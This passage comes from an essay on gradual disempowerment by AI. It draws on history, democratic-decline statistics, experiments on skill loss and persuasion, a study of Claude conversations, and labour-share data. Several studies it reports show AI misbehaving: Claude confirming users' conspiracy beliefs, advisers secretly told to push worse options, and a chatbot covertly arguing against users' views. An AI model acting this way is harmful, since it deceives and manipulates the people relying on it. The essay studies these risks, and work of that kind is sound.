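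To explain why the Crown lost power, Ross cites historians who trace the demand for representation in early modern England to the Crown's attempts to raise taxes. Kings needed money, and the people who had it wanted something in return. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war with the Scots. If he'd had another large source of income, such as oil, he might have managed without it. Another participant in the exchange said that medieval lords accepted a king because his court settled their disputes, and that kings undermined this reason for having a king when they tried to gain the absolute power they had long claimed.

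A workshop owner who can't run her business without AI is somewhat like the king, because she depends on others for what she needs most. But members of Parliament wanted power for themselves and took up arms to get it. An AI system that did what its owner wanted wouldn't seek power for itself. For Kulveit's comparison to work, the pressure has to come from the institution instead, as when a board replaces a chief executive who won't cut costs.

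Britain's royal family kept its palaces when it lost power, so its relative disempowerment was very mild. A country can easily afford to support one family in comfort, but an AI economy might not support eight billion people as well.

### Elected leaders who dismantle democracy

Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015. By January 2016 it had passed a law that let a minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television. It also refused to recognise judges whom the previous government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, and used its majority in parliament to install its own. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes similar methods in several other countries, where leaders weaken the courts, the press and independent organisations, often through laws that each look ordinary. *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg,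 2018) calls the process a game of deception.

Of the historical cases, democratic decline looks most like gradual disempowerment from the outside, because it happens in small steps while elections continue. It is also the one case for which researchers have counted how often people recover. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries' political systems year by year. It defines autocratization as a process in which a country becomes significantly less democratic. Democracy breaks down when the country stops being a democracy altogether, even if it still holds elections of some kind. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a U-turn as a decline that is closely followed by, and linked to, a recovery.

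| Episodes of decline | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All, including dictatorships that became harsher | 1900–2023 | 102 of 198 became U-turns (52%) |
| All, including dictatorships that became harsher | Last 30 years of that period | 73% became U-turns |
| Those that began in democracies | 1900–2023 | Democracy broke down in about 80%, and 46% ended in a U-turn after a breakdown |
| Those that began in democracies | 1994–2023 | Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 with a known outcome, and returned after 54% of breakdowns |

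The overall totals come from a presentation by Nord (2025). The 73% comes from the published version of the U-turn paper, which also reports that 90% of U-turns restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. The figures for democracies, from a V-Dem policy brief of January 2025, are more relevant here because a dictatorship that tightens its rule and then relaxes it counts as a U-turn even though its people never had much control to recover.

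Bianchi and colleagues think these figures encourage too much optimism. Of 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, they count 36 that began and ended without democracy. They also found that nearly 90% of countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 didn't keep up their regained level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi did, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. Both sets of findings can be right, because V-Dem measures whether democracy came back and Bianchi and colleagues measure whether it lasted.

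Brazil reversed its democratic decline. After Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019, he put generals in charge of ministries, and the number of military personnel in senior government posts rose by 438. Voters removed him in 2022, before democracy had broken down. V-Dem partly credits an independent electoral authority and civil groups that countered false stories. Some of Bolsonaro's supporters, believing his false claims of a rigged election, then attacked government buildings. The recovery has continued nonetheless, and *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* lists Brazil among the few countries now becoming more democratic. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts only 18 such countries, ten of which are recovering from a recent decline in democracy.

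V-Dem uses Türkiye as its example of a country that became trapped. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won power in the 2002 election. Voters approved changes to the courts in a 2010 referendum and a much stronger presidency in a 2017 referendum. By the time Erdoğan won re-election in 2023, democracy had been declining for well over a decade.

That length of time is typical of the cases that don't recover. In successful U-turns, countries began to reverse the decline, on average, about five years after it started. V-Dem knows of no democracy that returned to its previous level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia, where the outcome is still unclear. It concludes that people should act early.

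This is sensible advice, but the figures don't prove that waiting itself makes a decline harder to reverse. Weak or clumsy leaders tend to lose power early, so declines that last ten years mostly happen under leaders who were hard to remove from the start. A country that misses a U-turn can also regain democracy much later. Czechoslovakia lost its democracy in 1948 and regained it in 1989, far too late to count as a U-turn.

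The obstacles to recovery may apply to AI better than the success rates do. In Poland, Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but the Constitutional Tribunal it had packed blocked the next government's efforts to free public media from party control, and a president allied with the party used his veto. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the 2021 election on a promise of democratic reform, then found some of his inherited powers useful and began to restrict the opposition himself. A reforming council that inherited a town's AI system might have both problems, because it would depend on the old system to carry out its reforms and would soon find that system convenient.

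Democratic backsliding differs from gradual disempowerment because someone causes it deliberately. Brazilians who wanted to stop it could vote against Bolsonaro, but the residents of the imagined town have nobody to vote out, since no councillor set out to take their power away.

### People were still needed

In all of these cases, whoever gained power still needed people. Parliament needed taxpayers and soldiers as much as Charles I had. Erdoğan needs voters, judges and police officers. The ruler of an oil state needs less from his own citizens, but he still relies on soldiers who might refuse an order, and his money comes from countries where people work, drive and heat their homes. Rentier states are exceptions in a world economy that runs on human labour. If AI took over that labour everywhere, most states would depend as little on their citizens as rentier states do now.

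Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide even when they relied on people. But they argue that this reliance always left people with some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. In the exchange with Davidson, one participant observed that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the citizens' economic value.

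History is a poor guide to whether people could recover from gradual disempowerment. Oil states became more democratic when they ran short of money, and Brazilian voters removed a president who needed their votes to stay in office. A state that got its revenue, staff and defense from AI might never need anything that its people could withhold.

The same difference weakens the case for expecting absolute disempowerment. No government has ever been able to do without people entirely, so there is no record of how one would treat them. The nearest examples are the richest oil states, several of which have denied their citizens political power while paying for their comfort. They make relative disempowerment more plausible, but the further step to absolute disempowerment has no precedent on the scale of a whole society, so the case for it has to rest on theory.

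## Experiments on how reliance on AI affects judgement and skill

Researchers can test two smaller claims that the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on, though they can't test whether a whole society could take its work back after handing it to AI. The first claim is that people who delegate work to AI get worse at doing it or checking it, which makes delegation harder to reverse. The second is that AI can change what people want, in which case they might keep their votes and shares but use them differently.

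### Learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write code with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that they hadn't used before. Some of the engineers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone worked for up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The AI users finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

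The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The engineers without AI had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing them was good practice.

The AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also published the results for different ways of using the assistant.

| How engineers used the assistant | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
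|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

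Engineers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI and took no longer. But these groups were tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps better programmers were more likely to ask about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the task, and an engineer who understood little of Trio then might have learned it over the following weeks.

The AI users in this experiment failed to gain a skill, rather than losing one they already had. The same might have happened to the apprentices in the furniture workshop if the owner had kept them on but let AI do the difficult parts.

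### When the help disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after losing access to an AI assistant. They gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems, which took about 13 minutes. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

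The true gap was probably smaller. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking the AI. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had AI, so those who remained in the group without AI were probably better at fractions to begin with than those who remained in the AI group.

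Their second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people who remained, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most of the harm seemed to fall on the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Again, people had chosen how to use the AI.

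A six-point drop after 15 minutes doesn't mean that a year of AI use would cause a much larger one. The effect might have worn off by the next day, because people who asked for answers had missed 11 problems' worth of practice and some may have been annoyed to lose the assistant. They also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

### Doctors who already had the skill

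The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

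The study was observational, with neither doctors nor patients assigned at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later months may have been different from the earlier ones. For instance, if doctors tended to save the AI for patients who were likely to have growths, the detection rate without AI would have fallen even if the doctors were as good as ever. The drop remained after adjusting for known differences, but unknown ones could still explain it. If AI did cause the drop, it would be a striking example of people becoming worse at a job they had done for years.

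A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
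|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. This trial wasn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

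The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the experienced Norwegian doctors' rate could have fallen by up to about five points, close to the six-point drop in Poland. AI also didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. It is still unclear whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding polyps, and neither study supports a confident claim that skilled workers lose their skills within months.

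### Following an AI's advice

Skill offers little protection if people don't use it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported how 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. The analysts spent about an hour estimating how much an advice service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended either expanding or ending the service. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, where a competent analyst could defend either option. A coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for, and the agent had to argue honestly.

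The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had no influence. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its arguments moved the analysts by 17 points, which could have been chance. But its positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an adviser can influence a decision through the technical choices that lead up to it, though Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu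 merken* (2026) adds that the team registered its main plan only after 17 participants had started.

The analysts also did better work with AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer who read these results would have good reason to give every analyst an agent.

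Taking advice is fine when both options are reasonable, but it becomes a problem when everyone has the same adviser. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on a choice. If they all used one agent and followed its recommendation 86% of the time, the split would become 86 to 14. Many of the disagreements that might have led someone to reconsider the question would disappear, and the analysts would still consider the result their own judgement.

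Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, in which 233 people faced decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. They rated their options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers increased people's preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet 76% to 87% of their users called them helpful.

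Davidson expects people to spot harmful AI products by seeing others do better without them, but the participants in this experiment had no chance to make that comparison. People might find out within a month that a fitness tracker they actually bought was the wrong one, but they might never know how a friendship would have gone if they hadn't taken bad advice about it.

In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI that was usually wrong almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave more wrong answers, and felt about two and a half times as confident as people without the AI. Paying them for accuracy made them consult it less and answer more accurately, so they evidently still had some judgement of their own. However, they still seldom admitted that they didn't know.

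But many jobs reward finished work more reliably than correct work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work and finished less, so a manager who counted only completed tasks would have favored the people who delegated more.

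In the study of 50 analysts, by contrast, experience didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is probably because experts are good at catching mistakes, and an honest argument for a defensible option contains none. If so, even a workforce that kept all its skills could gradually leave judgement calls to AI.

### Changing people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with highly persuasive people, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to change their mind. Ordinary people shifted their ratings by 4.7 points, champion debaters by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

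The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. They didn't catch up even after coaching from the AI that had beaten them. AI also did better than professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

AI seems to have won by making more claims. It replied in under a second, wrote almost 300 words at a time, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

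*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions over weeks of use. The experiment had 3,160 participants. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of secret arguments moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

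This is the best evidence so far against the idea that AI could slowly and secretly talk people out of their political views. The chatbot had two months to pursue a definite aim with people who didn't know to be on guard, yet its effect was about a twentieth of that of an open argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest this is because AI persuades by giving people a lot of information about one subject, which a chatbot can rarely do if it has to wait for the subject to come up. As Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can't force anyone to have a long argument about economic policy. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that this pattern is general, and that the strong effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them.

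Persuasion fades, which limits how much a small effect can build up over many years. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect shrank at a constant rate, people lost about 30% of it every eight weeks. At that rate, a chatbot that added 1 point every eight weeks would never move opinion by much more than 3 points. Without fading, it would move opinion by 20 points in about three years.

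This calculation is rough, because the effects of repeated arguments may last longer than the effect of a single one. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which suggests that people lose most of it early and the rest more slowly. If a small part of each shift never fades, those parts could still add up over decades.

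Opposing arguments also help. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had AI discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who weren't sure whether to believe them. AI could make people believe the theories more or less, depending on its instructions. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. Later corrections undid the harm, which protects people as long as somebody they trust still offers corrections.

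### Influence that doesn't look like an argument

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against an opinion people already held on the policy. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead about slow cultural change that nobody would need to plan, and in which people might have no settled opinion to defend. The analysts who followed their agent 86% of the time were closer to that situation, since they had asked for help with questions that had no obvious answer.

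Advice can change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans for *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026) and let a random subset talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own household budget, and the assistant usually told them to spend less. The advice affected both their planned and actual spending, but they understood inflation no better than before. If millions of households asked the same assistant, its tendency to recommend spending less could affect the whole economy.

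An experiment with a control group also can't easily test a change that affects everyone at once. A person whose chatbot argues for a new policy still has friends, newspapers and colleagues whose views haven't changed, and they may persuade her to return to her old view. If the same AI systems also wrote the newspapers and advised her friends, she would hear the new view from them too. The eight-week result gives good reason to doubt that one hidden persuader can change someone's views much, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a culture where AI produces most of what people read.

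### From weeks to decades

All the participants in these studies grew up and learned to think without today's AI. The experiments on learning lasted less than two hours and the longest experiment on opinion lasted eight weeks, whereas gradual disempowerment could take decades. Longer use might do more damage, but people might also learn which tasks to keep for themselves. The few engineers who used AI to understand their code, not just produce it, had already found one way to keep some of the thinking for themselves.

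The experiments also don't show how institutions would respond. A hospital that noticed its doctors getting worse could have them do every fifth colonoscopy without AI, and a software company may need only a few engineers who understand Trio well. But an institution can lose skills even if none of its members do. If a ministry stops hiring caseworkers, the remaining ones may stay as skilled as ever, but the ministry will have no one with their skills once they have all retired. An experiment that tests only people who still have the job would miss this loss.

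How much lost skill matters also depends on whether people will need it again. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials have consistently shown that doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it. A patient whose doctor always has a good AI system gains little from the doctor's ability to work without one. The analysts with the AI agent made far fewer serious errors than those without it, so taking the agent away to preserve their skills would have led to more of them.

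This defence of delegation holds only while the tool is available and people have good reason to trust it. A hospital can check its AI against laboratory results and, over several years, against the number of cancers its doctors missed. A ministry that lets AI draft its benefit rules has no such results to check them against, so it has to rely on officials who understand the rules well enough to see what is wrong with them. Officials who learned the job by approving the AI's drafts may not have that understanding.

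## What records of AI use show so far

Experiments show how people respond to tasks that researchers set. To learn what people do with AI outside experiments, researchers have to use records such as chat transcripts, business surveys and national accounts. These records cover far more people than experiments do, but they rarely include a comparison group, which makes it harder to tell what AI caused.

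*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, was the first large study to search chat records for signs of disempowerment. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had both worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025.

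### Three ways a conversation can disempower someone

The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might instead pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when they actually value nature more. Or they might understand the forest and value it, but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates their position.

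Losing a skill isn't by itself disempowerment in this sense. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where they want to go. Deferring to an expert is disempowering only if it leaves someone with false beliefs or with choices that don't fit their values.

A transcript rarely shows what a person deeply values or what they did after the conversation. So the study mostly measured potential, meaning how far a conversation made one of these three things possible. Doctors have the same kind of potential because they control their patients' prescriptions and much of what patients understand about their own health, even if they never misuse that position. A user who asked Claude to make most of their decisions would get a high rating even if every decision was good.

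A small AI model first removed conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Occasionally asking for Claude's opinion on a question of values counted as mild, regularly asking it things like "am I a good person?" as moderate, and systematically leaving moral judgement to it as severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

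| What AI might distort | What counts as severe | Moderate or severe conversations analysed | Share of all conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 7,883 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 | 0.018% |

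Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, though, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

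The grades are approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one step of a human's. This is a lenient measure, because on a four-step scale a grader who always answered "mild" would be within one step of everything except the severe cases. According to the study, the results give a broad picture, and the rates should not be treated as precise.

### What people asked for

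When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it usually did so by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already suspected, or by giving exact-sounding answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what an ex-partner was thinking, rather than by inventing facts. When some users described technical glitches and odd coincidences, Claude agreed that people were conspiring against them. These conversations usually escalated as users built on each confirmation and sought another.

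People who delegated their actions to AI mostly wanted it to write messages for them to send. In some conversations about dating, Claude wrote message after message, emojis included, and told users to wait three or four hours before replying. Users often sent the messages unchanged and returned for the next one. Some regretted it afterwards, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

In both cases the users asked for this, and few objected to what they got. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to give up influence through choices that seem sensible at the time, and the dating conversations are a small, private example of this. But sending a girlfriend a message written by AI doesn't make it harder to write the next one yourself, except perhaps through lack of practice.

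The rates of actual harm amount to roughly 720 conversations for beliefs and 270 for actions, but they are probably too low. The raters could count a case only if signs of it appeared in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to tell Claude. Most people who had taken on false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them.

### Whether the problem is growing

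Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common that summer, then less common towards the end of the period.

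The increase roughly coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it happened over several months, which suggests the models weren't the only cause. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of it either, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 ratings come from affected conversations and 400 are complaints about code that doesn't work. If a better model ends those complaints, 600 ratings remain, and the same 20 make up 3.3% of them instead of 2%, although nobody has changed how they use Claude. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. The study couldn't separate these explanations, so the trend is a reason to keep measuring but weak evidence that AI was becoming more disempowering.

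Users gave the affected conversations a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of potential, and also for conversations in which someone seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. The share was much lower when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted it. So developers can use ratings to find harm that users notice, but relying on ratings may reward harm that users miss.

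This matters because developers use people's preferences to train AI. Oberman's model, in which an adviser seeks approval and so builds reliance, assumes an incentive of this kind. To test whether the incentive exists in practice, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude and collected 32 answers to each. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as Claude's usual ones. Training on the preference model's scores therefore wouldn't have made the problem much worse, but wouldn't have fixed it either.

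### Why the study can't measure society's influence

Under the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered, even though he can't leave his cell. The researchers chose this definition because they could see only single conversations and wanted a measure that didn't depend on how much power someone had to begin with. Everyone in a country could therefore be situationally empowered while its institutions ignored them. The residents of the town whose council approves whatever its AI recommends could qualify, since they might have accurate beliefs and sincere values and write their own letters of complaint.

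The sample also leaves out most of the places where gradual disempowerment would happen. It contains consumers' chats, so it wouldn't include a company's AI agent signing contracts or a ministry's system deciding claims. And the raters judged each conversation separately. If an assistant nudged ten million people in the same direction on one public question, the raters might find only mild disempowerment or none in each conversation, although together the conversations could decide an election.

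The study is most relevant to whether people would resist a slow loss of control. To do so, they would have to see what is happening, know what they want and act on it, and the study is about these three abilities. In December 2025, severe threats to these abilities were rare among users of one company's assistant. The rates may be quite different for other assistants, which have different personalities and users.

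### Workers' share of income

The longest-running relevant economic record is the labour share, the part of the value of output that goes to workers in pay and benefits. In most economic models, this share would fall if AI replaced people on a large scale.

The US labor share is certainly low. The latest official level, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, is 52.8%, the lowest since the figures began in 1947. The share was still falling in the third quarter, when it was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). A broader measure compares employees' pay and benefits with all the income in the economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that workers received 49.6% on this measure in the third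 quarter, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for most of this. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in a November 2026 speech that the labour share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before chatbots became popular. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), he added that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep in the year before his speech. He listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by a few firms, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he also said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, though he saw signs that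 AI was replacing some younger and less experienced ones.

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, who blogs as econjared, gives a simple formula for how the share moves:

change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity

If pay and prices both rise by 3% and productivity (output per hour of work) rises by 1.5%, the labour share falls by about 1.5%. The fall is the same whether the extra productivity came from AI, a new warehouse or staff working harder, so a falling share alone doesn't show the cause.

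In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and investment in equipment, rather than to AI. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 1.7% on only 0.3% more hours, while pay was flat or slightly down after an oil-driven rise in prices. By Bernstein's formula, that combination alone would lower the labour share. Daco still expects AI to concentrate profits in a few large firms, and he doesn't think the labour share will necessarily stop falling at 50%.

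Part of the decline also comes from a change in how earnings are classified. Changes in US tax law have made it cheaper for some business owners, such as doctors who own their practices, to take their earnings as profit instead of salary. Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that this accounts for about a third of the fall. It doesn't explain the rest, and Barr also found a downward trend after such adjustments.

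The choice of what to count affects the recent trend too. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, leaves taxes on production and imports out of the total, since neither workers nor owners receive them. By this measure, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022. But the company concluded from data up to early 2026 that the further, AI-driven fall many people expect "hasn't happened yet".

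A more basic objection is that a smaller share of income for workers doesn't have to mean more for shareholders. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) compares early 2015 with early 2026.

| Type of US income | Growth, 2015 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Dividends and interest paid out | 52% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Rental income, including the rent homeowners save by owning | 92% |
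| Company profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long is right that some of the money went to governments and homeowners. The case is weaker on company profits, because profits a company keeps still belong to its shareholders and usually raise the value of their shares. Long also doesn't discuss how retained profits affect control. Managers decide how to spend them, whereas households decide how to spend wages and dividends. If households steer production mainly by buying things, a shift from wages to retained profits reduces their influence over it, even if every dollar goes into useful research. The argument for gradual disempowerment predicts such a shift, but an ordinary investment boom would also produce one.

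The labour share also does not measure who owns the capital. Barr reported that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half about 2%. These figures support Davidson's concession that few people would have much income from capital.

### What firms do with AI

Far more firms could use AI than do. About a quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. These figures are a poor measure of how much firms have handed over to AI, because a bakery that has AI word its adverts counts the same as a bank that has AI approve its loans. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not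 risen.

AI's abilities have grown much faster than this. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do at least as well as a professional on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

The gap may exist because firms take time to reorganise, in which case AI may replace many workers quickly once they have. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Or it may exist because clients pay people for more than doing a well-described project, and somebody still has to decide what is worth doing and take the blame when it goes wrong. The index can't show which explanation is right, because it measures whether AI could do the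 work, not whether anyone is using AI to do it.

Inside firms that use AI, the work is changing more visibly than the number of jobs. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The working group found no consistent change in the skills they needed.

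Supervision could preserve people's influence or become a formality. A machine operator who stops the line when something looks wrong has real control. But Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in an August 2026 position paper that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how often supervisors reject what the AI proposes and whether they are right to, which they can't learn from a count of job descriptions.

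### Governments that draft, consult and decide with AI

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked it for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged to his 35 colleagues, and told them where it came from only after it had passed.

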